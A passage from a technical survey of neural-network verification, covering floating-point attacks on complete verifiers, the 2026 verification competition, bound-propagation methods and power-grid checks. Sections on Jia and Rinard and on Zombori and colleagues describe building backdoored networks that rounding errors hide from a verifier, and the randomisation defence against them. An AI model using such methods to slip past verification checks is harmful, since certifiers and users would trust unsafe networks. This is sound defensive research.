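In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) deliberately searched for such narrow margins. They used MIPVerify, the verifier of Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, on one MNIST and one CIFAR-10 network, both trained to resist small changes to an image. They ran each network with five ways of computing its convolutional layers, all available in the widely used PyTorch library.

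1. They started with an image that MIPVerify had certified and darkened it until the verifier would only just certify it.
2. They used the verifier to find the permitted change that brought the darkened image closest to a wrong class.
3. They added random changes of up to 2 × 10^−7 to patches of the resulting image, staying within the permitted limits, until the network misclassified it.

The third step works because tiny changes to the input alter the rounding errors irregularly, even when no neuron switches on or off.

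They tried this on 32 images from each collection with all five implementations. Of the 320 attempts, 82 succeeded, although the verifier had certified in each of these cases that no such image existed. Against Winograd convolution, a fast algorithm with larger rounding errors, 32 of 64 attempts succeeded. Against each of the other implementations, 8 to 18 did. In 18 cases, the network already misclassified the image from the second step, before any random changes.

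These numbers show that a complete verifier's answer does not guarantee how the network behaves when it runs. They don't measure how often certificates fail in practice, because the first step selects images at the edge of what the verifier will certify.

Loose bounds gave some protection. CROWN, the bound-propagation method, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. It overestimates how far the output can move, so it certifies only images with some margin to spare.

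A complete verifier could leave a margin for rounding errors, for example by checking pixel changes of up to 0.1 and claiming safety only up to 0.09999. Jia and Rinard object that nobody has shown this margin to be large enough, and that a malicious designer could make the rounding error larger. They built a network with a neuron whose highest possible value before the ReLU is exactly zero. CROWN proved that the neuron never switches on, but rounding errors switched it on in all five implementations, which changed the network's answer. A final layer that multiplies the scores by 10 million could make the wrong answer look confident.

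### A backdoor that the verifier missed

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, designed a network in which a rounding error changes the result completely. Its central neuron computes

C = ReLU(ω·B − ω + 1),

where ω is a huge number. B comes from earlier neurons. It equals 1 when the input x is at most 0.5 and falls steadily above that. If B is 1, the two large terms cancel and C is 1. If B is even slightly below 1, the sum is negative and C is 0. The real network adds the 1 last and gets this right. A solver that adds the 1 to one of the large terms first loses it and finds that C is always 0.

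They tested 8,500 versions of this network, with ω from 2^54 to 2^70. MIPVerify gave the wrong answer on every version, whether the solver was Gurobi, CPLEX or GLPK.

They then used C as a hidden switch, or *backdoor*, in an MNIST network that Tjeng and colleagues had verified. If the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the switch makes the network output the next digit up. This pixel is black in every MNIST image, so the network's accuracy doesn't change. But the verifier allows each pixel to change by 0.1, which is enough to trigger the switch, so every image has a counterexample. MIPVerify found counterexamples for only 4.38% of images, the same share as before the backdoor was added.

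A weight as large as 10^17 would look suspicious, but the designer can spread it over many layers as smaller weights that multiply together. With 50 layers, weights of about 2.1 give a product of 2^54. The verifier gave wrong results for networks disguised this way in more than 92% of tests when the product was 2^54, and in every test when it was larger.

Zombori and colleagues also ran brief tests on other verifiers, without tuning them.

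| Verifier | Small network | MNIST network with the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| ReluVal | correct | not tested |
| Neurify | wrong for large input domains | all 1,000 images wrongly certified |
| nnenum | wrong after a small change to the network | 180 of 980 wrongly certified, the rest undecided |
| RefinePoly | not tested | 33 of 980 wrongly certified, the rest undecided |

Neurify's bounds included infinite and invalid values, so an ordinary software bug may explain its result. RefinePoly combines a MILP with DeepPoly, which its developers claim accounts for rounding.

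The proposed defence is to change every weight at random by up to one part in a billion before verification. The two large terms then no longer cancel, and their difference, typically in the millions or more, is too large to be lost in rounding. Half the time, the difference is negative and the backdoor never opens. Otherwise, the backdoor still works but the verifier can detect it. In one such test, the verifier found counterexamples for 98.3% of images. The network's accuracy stayed at 98.11%.

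A certifying authority could approve the altered network instead of the one the designer submitted. Zombori and colleagues present the alteration only as a defence against their own attack, and they expect that other attacks are possible.

### Testing the verifiers

Software bugs can also produce false proofs, and standard benchmarks are poor at revealing them. On a hard problem, nobody knows the right answer, so a false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. Some benchmarks make finding one less likely by leaving out problems with easy counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues report that one benchmark of image networks in the 2026 competition leaves out such problems, and that its creators warn it may not expose unsound verifiers.

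*SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this with planted counterexamples. Its developers train each network to give wrong answers at chosen inputs and correct, robust answers almost everywhere else. Attacks based on local search then find nothing, so the verifier has to carry out its full calculation, and any proof it reports is false. The benchmark has 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples, and it revealed bugs in three leading verifiers: α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports that the competition included a version in which every problem had a counterexample.

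A verifier could pass that version by never reporting a proof. SAT ReLU, another benchmark in the competition, tests both kinds of answer. Its creator, Edoardo Manino, generated 50 random 3-SAT formulas that have a solution and 50 that don't, and turned each into a network with one hidden layer, much as in the proof that verification is NP-hard. The first output reaches 1 only if every clause is true. The second must be zero or less, which excludes inputs other than 0 and 1. One way to do this is to add up

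ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

over all the variables. For x between 0 and 1, this expression is zero only at 0 and 1, and it is 0.5 at x = 0.5, the input that slipped through the original NP-hardness proof.

The verifier ACT checks itself differently, by running the network on sample inputs and comparing the values with the bounds it has calculated. In the two-neuron example, the input (0.9, 0.9) gives the first neuron z = 1.8, so a calculated upper bound of 1.5 would be wrong. This check can reveal a bug even when the verifier's final answer is right.

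### The competition's rule on counterexamples

Most of the correct answers in the competition are not known in advance, so if two tools give different answers, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one, so one error cancels 15 correct answers.

Until 2026, a counterexample counted even if it broke the stated conditions by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that two contradictory answers could therefore both count as correct. In the two-neuron example, the claim that y always stays below 2.00005 is true, because the maximum of y is 2. But if each input may exceed its limit by 0.0001, the input (1.0001, 0) gives y = 2.0002 and appears to refute the claim.

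The 2026 rule allows no tolerance on the inputs. The organisers run the network on the submitted input with a fixed version of standard software and ignore the output the tool reported.

- If the output violates the claim exactly, the counterexample is valid, and tools that reported a proof lose points.
- If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earns full points, but its result doesn't count against the others.

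The input (1.0001, 0) is now invalid. The input (1, 0) gives y = 2, which is only 0.00005 short of 2.00005, so a tool that submits it still earns full points, as does a tool that proves the claim. Two tools can therefore still give contradictory answers and both score, but a tool with a correct proof is no longer penalised when another submits a borderline counterexample. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, since the reference software also rounds its results.

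The number of incorrect results is a poor measure of how often verifiers produce false proofs, because it can include faulty counterexamples. Agate's developer attributes part of the new tool's poor performance in 2026 to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The count also leaves out false proofs for which nobody finds a counterexample. Another entrant, SobolBox, can report that a claim holds after a sample-based search, and its developer describes those answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

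### Proofs that a second program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once. A verifier can make its proofs checkable too by recording why each case contains no counterexample. For a linear program, the record is a list of non-negative multipliers. Multiplying the constraints by these numbers and adding the results gives the bound.

For the claim y ≤ 2.5 in the two-neuron example, the proof has three cases.

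- If neuron 1 is off, y equals h2. Half of h2 ≤ x1 − x2 + 2(1 − b2) plus half of h2 ≤ 2·b2 gives y ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1. Adding half of x1 ≤ 1 and half of −x2 ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2.
- If neuron 1 is on and neuron 2 is off, y equals x1 + x2. Adding x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2.
- If both neurons are on, y equals 2·x1, and twice x1 ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2.

A checker confirms that the three cases cover every possibility and repeats these additions with exact fractions, so nobody needs to trust the solver. Because the checker doesn't search, it can be a much smaller program than the solver.

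The solver's multipliers can even be slightly wrong. Suppose rounding changes the first two from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.501 and 0.499. The sum becomes

h2 ≤ 0.501(x1 − x2) + 1.002 − 0.004·b2,

which is at most 2.004. This bound is a little weaker than 2 but still valid, and it still proves the claim. Rounding errors in the multipliers can make a proof fail, but they can't make a false claim pass the check.

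A complete proof must also justify the neuron bounds, since the constants l and u appear in the constraints. If the bounds came from linear programs, each bound needs its own multipliers. A general-purpose solver simplifies the problem and adds its own cuts, and the proof must justify these steps or avoid them.

The length of the proof depends on the number of cases. Tight neuron bounds reduce that number, so they would shorten the proof of the main search, but proving the bounds adds to the total length.

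The alternative is to solve the whole MILP in exact fractions. Jia and Rinard expected this to be too slow, and noted that no one had yet applied exact solvers to neural networks. The neuron bounds would also have to be calculated exactly.

### From the exact network to the one that runs

Proof checking and exact solving remove the solver's rounding errors, but the network can still make its own when it runs. Suppose a backdoor stays inactive as long as a neuron that computes ReLU(10^17 + 1 − 10^17) outputs 1. In exact arithmetic it always does, so a correct proof would certify the network. A computer that adds from left to right in double precision gets 0, which activates the backdoor. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) examines this difference between the verified network and the one that runs, and illustrates it with a classifier that swaps its two classes only in certain computing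 environments.

One way to cover the deployed network is *outward rounding*. The verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that its own errors can only widen the bounds. It then widens them further to allow for the network's rounding. For neuron C in the backdoor, with ω = 2^54 in double precision, the largest possible error in the sum is about

3 × 1.1 × 10^−16 × 3.6 × 10^16 ≈ 12.

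The verifier would establish only that C lies between 0 and about 13, and would not certify the network. It would also fail to certify some safe networks with very small margins, so it would no longer be complete.

The allowance for rounding error has to match the way the network runs. Jia and Rinard warn that switching to Winograd convolution or lower precision could invalidate the guarantee, and recommend that sound verifiers specify which implementations their results cover. The developers of PyRAT, a tool in the 2026 competition, claim that it is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor.

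The other way is to change the network so that rounding errors no longer affect the result. In a *quantised* network, every weight and every neuron's output is a multiple of a fixed step. If both steps are 1/16, every exact weighted sum is a multiple of 1/256, provided the added constants are too. As long as the computer's error is below 1/512, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of 1/256 gives the exact result, whatever the order of the additions. The deployed network then computes the same function as the exact one.

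A MILP can describe this extra rounding, but it needs another integer variable wherever the network rounds a value to a coarser step. When Jia and Rinard proposed the approach in 2020, they noted that there was much less research on training and verifying quantised networks than ordinary ones.

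## Specialised solvers and the sizes now within reach (from 2021)

A general-purpose MILP solver usually solves a linear program for each case it examines. The leading verifiers of the 2020s also use branch and bound, but they bound each case with a series of matrix multiplications. These bounds can be slightly looser than those from a linear program, but a graphics processor can compute them for thousands of cases at once.

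### Working backwards from the output

Linear bound propagation, as in the 2018 method CROWN, works backward from the output to the inputs. Computing an upper bound takes four steps.

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs h.
2. Replace the h of each unstable neuron with a straight line in z. If h has a positive weight, use a line that lies above the ReLU. If the weight is negative, use one that lies below it.
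3. Replace each z with its weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and collect the terms. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the inputs remain.
4. Pick the best value for each input separately, which is easy when the domain is a box.

In the two-neuron example, both weights are positive and the upper line is h ≤ z/2 + 1. Substituting it for both neurons gives

y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

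This is the same bound that the linear program gave, but obtained without an optimisation solver. Interval arithmetic, which never cancels the two x2 terms, gave a bound of 4.

The lines depend on the neuron bounds l and u. The method finds these bounds by running the same steps for each earlier neuron, as if that neuron were the output.

### Tuning the slopes

The neuron bounds determine the best line above the ReLU, but the line below it can have any slope α between 0 and 1, since h ≥ αz holds for all of them.

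The choice matters for the network y − x1 from the discussion of joint inequalities. Its smallest output is 0, at the centre of the square. Using a lower line for each neuron gives

y − x1 ≥ (α1 + α2 − 1)·x1 + (α1 − α2)·x2.

If both slopes are 0 or both are 1, the lower bound is −1. If both are 1/2, the right-hand side vanishes and the bound is 0.

α-CROWN, published in 2021, looks for good slopes by gradient ascent. It calculates how the bound changes with each slope, adjusts all the slopes slightly in the direction that improves the bound, and repeats. Every choice along the way gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop at any time. With the best slopes, the bound equals that of the linear program with the same neuron bounds.

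### Multipliers for splits and cuts

If the bound doesn't settle the claim, the verifier splits an unstable neuron, as a MILP solver does. In the two-neuron example, bound propagation gives the same values for the maximum as the linear programs did: 3 before any split and 2 in all three final cases.

When a neuron is on, a bound that replaces h with z may also need the condition that z is positive. Suppose we want the smallest output when neuron 1 is on. Using h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 ≥ 0 gives y ≥ x1 + x2, which is −2 at (−1, −1). But neuron 1 is off at that input, so the input doesn't belong to this case. The bound is also worse than the 0 we get before the split from h ≥ 0 for both neurons.

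β-CROWN, also from 2021, adds the missing condition through a multiplier β ≥ 0. Since x1 + x2 can't be negative in this case, subtracting β(x1 + x2) keeps the lower bound valid:

y ≥ (x1 + x2) − β(x1 + x2) = (1 − β)(x1 + x2).

With β = 1, the bound is 0 again. Gradient ascent tunes the multipliers along with the slopes.

Cuts work in the same way. GCP-CROWN (2022) gives each extra inequality its own multiplier. For the two-neuron example, we can use the joint inequality h1 + h2 ≤ 1 + x1. With a multiplier γ between 0 and 1, the upper bound becomes

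y ≤ x1 + 2 − γ ≤ 3 − γ.

As γ rises from 0 to 1, the bound falls from 3 to the exact maximum of 2, without any splitting. BICCOS (2024) derives cuts from the search. For example, if the search has ruled out any counterexample with neurons 3 and 7 both on, the inequality b3 + b7 ≤ 1 removes that combination from all the other cases.

### Why graphics processors help

The cases in a search share the network's weights and differ only in their splits, slopes and multipliers, so a graphics processor can run the same matrix multiplications on all of them at once. The simplex method is harder to run this way because each step depends on the previous one and the sequence of steps differs from case to case.

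*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) compares the speed of Gurobi and the paper's own method at tightening neuron bounds during branch and bound. Gurobi took 2.47 seconds per round, even when stopped after ten simplex steps. The paper's method took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor, and both had mean errors below 0.001. Gurobi's simplex method runs on an ordinary processor, so the hardware accounts for part of the difference in speed.

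Memory limits how many cases a processor can hold at once. For an image with 3,072 input values, a bound on one output needs 3,072 coefficients per case, or about 12 kB in single precision. Bounding all 4,096 neurons of a hidden layer needs 12.6 million coefficients per case, or about 50 MB. A processor with 24 GB of memory could hold fewer than 500 such cases, even if it stored nothing else.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, identify memory as the practical limit on verification, because standard implementations keep all the weights and coefficients on one processor. They adapt two techniques from large-model training to spread this data over several processors.

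On small networks, the advantage can disappear, as it did when Xu and colleagues tested β-CROWN.

### Updating the neuron bounds during the search

Each split shrinks the set of inputs left to check, so the neuron bounds could be tighter in each resulting case. But existing verifiers usually calculate the bounds once at the start and keep them, because recalculating them takes too long. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a full update can take 10 seconds per case for a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons.

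Clip-and-Verify uses linear conditions that the verifier has already computed. Some come from splits, and others come from the claim being verified, since the verifier only still needs to check inputs that could violate it.

*Relaxed clipping* shrinks the input box and recalculates the neuron bounds from the old linear formulas. In the two-neuron example, it proves y ≤ 2.5 without a split, as Grimstad and Andersson's limits on the output did, but it doesn't need to solve any linear programs. For the larger network above, it takes 0.3 seconds per case instead of 10.

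*Complete clipping* applies a condition directly to one neuron. Suppose neuron 1 is off, so x1 + x2 ≤ 0, and we want an upper bound on another neuron with z = 2·x1 + x2. Over the full box, z can reach 3. Relaxed clipping doesn't help, because x1 and x2 can each still take any value from −1 to 1. With a multiplier β ≥ 0, however, we get

z ≤ (2 − β)·x1 + (1 − β)·x2 ≤ |2 − β| + |1 − β|.

At β = 1, the bound is 1, which is exact because z equals 1 at (1, −1). The best β is always either zero or a value at which one of the coefficients becomes zero, so the method only has to sort these values and find the best one. This is equivalent to solving a fractional knapsack problem by taking items in order of value per unit weight. When there are several conditions, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time, which gives a valid bound that may not be the tightest possible.

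Zhou and colleagues report 96% fewer cases in branch and bound on their best benchmark. Running time falls by less than that if each case takes longer to process. They also report proving more claims than before on several benchmarks. The method is now part of α,β-CROWN.

### Searching for a bad input

To find counterexamples, Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026), in *E-Globe*, combine β-CROWN with a local search that describes each ReLU exactly without a yes/no variable:

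z = p − q, h = p, p ≥ 0, q ≥ 0 and p·q = 0.

At most one of p and q can be positive, so h equals z when z is positive and zero otherwise. The product of p and q makes the problem nonlinear, and the solver may stop at an input that is worse than those nearby but not the worst overall. But every solution gives an input and the network's actual output for it, up to a tiny numerical tolerance, so any solution that violates the claim is a counterexample. The solution's pattern of on and off neurons also helps β-CROWN choose which neuron to split next.

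For ten MNIST images with pixel changes of up to 0.1, the local search came within 4% of the true worst case on average. It took 1.4 seconds per image, while a MILP took 161. On 100 CIFAR-10 problems, the MILP's time rose almost exponentially with the number of binary variables, and many runs reached the 2,500-second limit. Above about 120 binary variables, the MILP typically took around 100 times as long as the local search.

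This comparison favours the local search, because only the MILP has to prove that no worse input exists. MILPs with more than 120 variables can also be solved. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake's verifier settled 97% of the images for a network that had 546 unstable neurons on average.

On the CIFAR-10 problems, Li and colleagues also compared their search with a gradient-based attack. For pixel changes of up to 0.03, they reported that the attack found the best value on 42% of the problems and their search found it on all of them. But they recorded no value for the attack when it failed to find a counterexample, although every input it tries gives a valid bound on the worst case. The attack was also much faster, taking about 0.002 seconds per problem.

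There is less evidence for the full system. Li and colleagues claim that it is two to three orders of magnitude faster than MILP verifiers, depending on the optimality gap the user accepts. They show this on one problem, which took a MILP verifier over 2,000 seconds, with gaps from 0.01 to 1. They classify E-Globe as formally incomplete, although they say it settles nearly all problems in practice.

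### The 2026 competition

The annual verification competition compares the specialised tools on the same problems. In 2026, it had 13 entrants, and its regular track consisted of the 24 benchmarks that at least half of them had voted for, with 3,373 queries in total. On each benchmark, the best tool received 100 points and the others received a proportional share. Tools earned no bonus for finishing before the time limit.

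Entrants could choose between three cloud computers of equal cost. The top eight all chose one that had a graphics processor with 24 GB of memory. The table shows the top four and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that finished ninth.

| Tool | Score, out of 2,400 | Claims proved | Counterexamples | Queries solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
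| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |

SuperSimple runs a gradient-based attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits a neuron. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Branch and bound seems to matter much more for proofs than for counterexamples, although SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor, which may explain part of the gap.

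α,β-CROWN's developers proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, one of them with outside collaborators. Vibecheck scored slightly higher than α,β-CROWN on those seven (646 points to 644), so they don't explain α,β-CROWN's overall lead. The scores depend on tuning, because developers choose their tools' settings. Ladner and colleagues list reducing this tuning among the ideas for future competitions.

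Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. It combines bound propagation, slope tuning and MILP solving with a new branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors. Bak also helped organise the competition.

The organisers recorded no incorrect results for Vibecheck in the regular track, and it answered all 100 SAT ReLU queries correctly. These results are evidence against frequent bugs, although most of the other benchmarks are poor at revealing false proofs.

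### Where mixed-integer programming survives

Several specialised tools still use a MILP for part of the work, including α,β-CROWN (on smaller networks), Vibecheck and Bright. Bright, which finished seventh, searches with bound propagation on a graphics processor and lets users pass some of the remaining cases to a MILP solver. A general-purpose solver can quickly finish a case that has few unstable neurons left, and its own cuts and preprocessing may save many splits.

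A MILP is also convenient when the problem includes yes/no variables outside the network. In the two-level power-grid problems, for example, the optimality conditions for the larger grids needed hundreds of these variables. Bound propagation is designed for functions that run from inputs to outputs, and these conditions don't have that form.

### Parameters are a poor measure of difficulty

The number of parameters is a poor guide to whether a tool can verify a network. The table shows how α,β-CROWN performed on eight of the regular benchmarks. The time limits are averages per query.

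| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Proved | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU, stability of a drone | 275 | 6 | 27 s | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
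| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 600 s | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| image generators | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 1,030 s | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 1,200 s | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Four tools proved at least 15 of the 18 claims about VGG16, an image classifier and the largest network in the competition. But only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of the claims about the 275-parameter network.

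The size of the input domain explains much of this difference. The VGG16 claims concern small changes to particular images. Some let only one pixel change, which means at most three input values (one per colour), and others let every pixel change. If the permitted changes are small enough, nearly all of the network's neurons are stable and verification requires few splits. The 18 proofs therefore don't show that VGG16 is safe against larger changes or on other images. The claims about the 275-parameter network cover whole rings of states around a drone's target, and many more neurons can switch on and off across such a region.

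Networks with many parameters but few inputs can also be easy to verify. The lattice networks have only two inputs, and five tools solved all 32 queries. With so few inputs, a verifier can split the input domain into smaller boxes instead of splitting neurons.

Li and colleagues measured how quickly the bounds deteriorate as the domain grows. On ten MNIST images, α-CROWN's bound was off by 0.47 on average when each pixel could change by 0.01, and by 35.5 when each pixel could change by 0.1. Making the domain ten times as wide therefore made the error 76 times as large.

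The type of neuron matters too. In the traffic-sign networks, each neuron outputs −1 or 1 and jumps between the two. Straight lines approximate this jump badly, and no tool proved any claim about these networks.

The shares in the table don't measure how often verification succeeds in general, because the α,β-CROWN team filtered the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks to remove problems that simple bound propagation could already solve. It also removed transformer queries where an attack found a counterexample.

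### Networks trained to be easy to verify

Ladner and colleagues describe a study by Konstantin Kaulen that gives a better estimate of how often verification fails. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six image classifiers trained to have tight bounds, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per check. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 (about 5%) didn't finish, and these alone took almost 35 days of computing time.

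| Images and permitted change per pixel | Network | Accuracy | Proved safe | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

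The unfinished checks make it impossible to tell which of the first two networks is safer. The standard network is safe on 66.0% to 72.6% of the images, and the wide one on 60.3% to 74.6%.

On CIFAR-10, fewer checks were unfinished at the larger permitted change, 8/255, than at 2/255. The apparent conflict with the earlier finding about domain size arises because each network was trained for the change used to test it, and training for a larger change pushes a network harder towards tight bounds. The networks trained for 8/255 are easier to verify but much less accurate, and the images they misclassify need no search. This accounts for only part of the difference, because even among correctly classified images, about 2% of checks were unfinished at 8/255, compared with 8% and 17% at 2/255.

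Kaulen turned 60 of these problems into a competition benchmark and deliberately included many slow ones. α,β-CROWN solved 38 and Vibecheck 33, while no other tool solved more than 20.

### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU, such as products of two values that both depend on the input. The competition's two vision transformers have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their designers deliberately kept them small and replaced one standard operation with one that is easier to verify. Even so, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 queries undecided with pixel changes of 1/255.

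Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. This result needs independent confirmation because the benchmark is unlikely to expose a false proof and ACT gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks.

Work on language models often uses *zonotopes*. A zonotope is a centre point plus a combination of fixed directions, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. A linear layer turns one zonotope into another exactly. For other operations, the method uses a linear approximation and adds a new direction to cover the error. In the two-neuron example, each ReLU becomes

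h = z/2 + 0.5 + 0.5·e, with e between −1 and 1.

Adding the two neurons gives y = x1 + 1 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2, which lies between −1 and 3. The upper bound is the same as before, but the lower bound is −1 instead of 0.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to language models with the verifier CORA. It notes that verifiers usually give up completeness to handle large networks. It also cites ZonoGPT, a 2026 paper from the NeuralSAT team, whose title describes the work only as a step "towards" a method for large GPT models.

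*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines whether GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, keeps the same highest-scoring next token (a word or part of a word) when the numbers that represent the input text change slightly. Computing detailed bounds on the scores of all 50,257 possible tokens was intractable, so the method computes them for a smaller selection.

With changes of up to 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. But its certificates aren't proofs like those of the other verifiers. The method multiplies its estimated error by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of the samples, but some certificates in the tests were false. With a factor of 2, there were no false certificates in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model, though this doesn't guarantee that the factor is large enough for other inputs.

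A more modest approach is to verify only a small network that works on a language model's output. In the competition's safeNLP benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the sentence from that list. One of the two datasets concerns users who ask a chatbot whether it is human. For each sentence, the benchmark uses the smallest box that contains the lists for a set of generated variations with similar meanings. The verifier must prove that the classifier gives the right answer throughout the box.

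α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both solved all 1,080 queries, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. The proofs cover every point in the box, but a new variation of the sentence may fall outside it, because the language model that produces the numbers isn't part of the verified network. Conversely, a counterexample may be a list of numbers that no real sentence produces.

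## Physical laws that are not linear (from 2021)

The worst-case results for power grids relied on the DC approximation, which makes every limit linear in the network's output. Real grids follow the AC equations, which contain products of voltages. How much harder this makes verification depends on where the nonlinear term appears and whether the solver has to maximise or minimise it.

### Which constraints keep the problem convex

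With every neuron's on/off state fixed, the input domain and the limit determine what kind of problem remains.

| Input domain | Limit to check | Kind of problem | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| polytope | linear | MILP | a generator's maximum output |
| ellipsoid | linear | mixed-integer convex | loads that vary together |
| polytope | lower limit on y1² + y2² | mixed-integer convex | minimum voltage |
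| polytope | upper limit on y1² + y2² | non-convex | maximum current on a line |
| polytope | limit on a product or a sine | non-convex | power at a node |

Ellipsoids suit correlated inputs. Giraud and colleagues drew their demand samples with a correlation of 0.75 between loads, but verified their networks on a box. The box includes corners where some loads are at their maximum and others at their minimum, which an ellipsoid could leave out. In the two-neuron example, the domain x1² + x2² ≤ 1 cuts off the corners of the square. Branch and bound works as before and again finds a maximum of 2, at (1, 0).

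The function y1² + y2² is bowl-shaped, so it has only one lowest point, which the solver looks for when checking a lower limit. To check an upper limit, the solver has to find the highest point, which for a box is always at a corner. A box with n dimensions has 2^n corners, and many of them may be local maxima.

A product such as y1·y2 curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, so it is difficult for the solver whether it maximises or minimises. General-purpose solvers can handle such problems by also splitting the ranges of continuous variables, as in the Lyapunov checks of Schwan and colleagues, but this adds many cases.

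### Replacing a circle with a polygon

An upper limit on a magnitude, y1² + y2² ≤ S², confines the output to a circle. Linear checks can prove it if we replace the circle with a polygon inside it. We choose 12 evenly spaced directions, with angles θ of 0°, 30°, 60° and so on, and use a MILP to check for each that

y1·cos θ + y2·sin θ ≤ S·cos 15°.

The left-hand side is the length of the output's projection onto that direction. Every output lies within 15° of one of the 12 directions, so its projection onto that one is at least its magnitude times cos 15°. If all 12 checks succeed, the magnitude can't exceed S.

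Since cos 15° is about 0.966, the checks may reject a network whose largest magnitude is within 3.4% of the limit, but they never accept one that exceeds it. A projection is never longer than the output, so any projection greater than S gives a counterexample.

Suppose the two-neuron example returns h1 and h2 separately instead of adding them. The possible outputs fill a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), so the largest magnitude is 2. The largest projection is also 2, at 0° and 90°, which proves that the magnitude is at most 2/cos 15°, or about 2.07. The 12 checks can therefore prove a limit of 2.1 but not one of 2.05, even though both hold. With 24 directions, the proven bound falls to about 2.02, which is low enough to prove the 2.05 limit.

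Giraud and colleagues use a formula with the same effect:

max(|y1|, |y2|) + 0.414·min(|y1|, |y2|).

This never underestimates the magnitude and overestimates it by at most about 8%, because it is equivalent to a polygon with eight directions and 1/cos 22.5° is about 1.082. In a MILP, it needs six extra yes/no variables.

### Why a DC certificate doesn't carry over

In the AC equations, the voltage at each node consists of two numbers, its real and imaginary parts. The currents are linear in these numbers, but power is voltage times current, so it contains products. The equations include both *active power*, in MW, which does useful work, and *reactive power*, in MVAr, which flows back and forth without doing work but still takes up capacity on the lines. The DC model leaves out reactive power.

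In the triangle grid, suppose a DC certificate shows that the limited line never carries more than its limit of 60 MW. If the line also carries 25 MVAr of reactive power, the combined flow is

√(60² + 25²) = 65 MVA,

which is 5 above the limit. A low voltage makes this worse, because the same power then needs more current, and current is what heats the line. With its constant voltages, the DC model also can't check voltage limits at all.

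Reactive power can be large. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis, 2021) lists a maximum load of 7,239 MW for the 162-node grid, but 12,005 MVA when reactive power is included.

### Generator limits and line limits

Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis trained networks to predict every generator's active and reactive power from the demands. They used grids with 14, 39, 118 and 162 nodes, and small networks with 5 or 20 neurons per hidden layer.

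Checking the generator limits is still a MILP, because the network outputs the generators' power directly and the limits are linear. This check doesn't use the AC equations.

The line limits are much harder to check. The network doesn't predict line currents, so the program has to include the voltages as unknowns and require them to satisfy the AC equations, which are quadratic and non-convex. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis found that a convex relaxation of these equations wasn't tight enough for worst-case guarantees, so they gave the exact equations to Gurobi. Gurobi didn't reach a proven optimum within five hours on the 39-node grid, even though it had solved much larger networks under the DC model.

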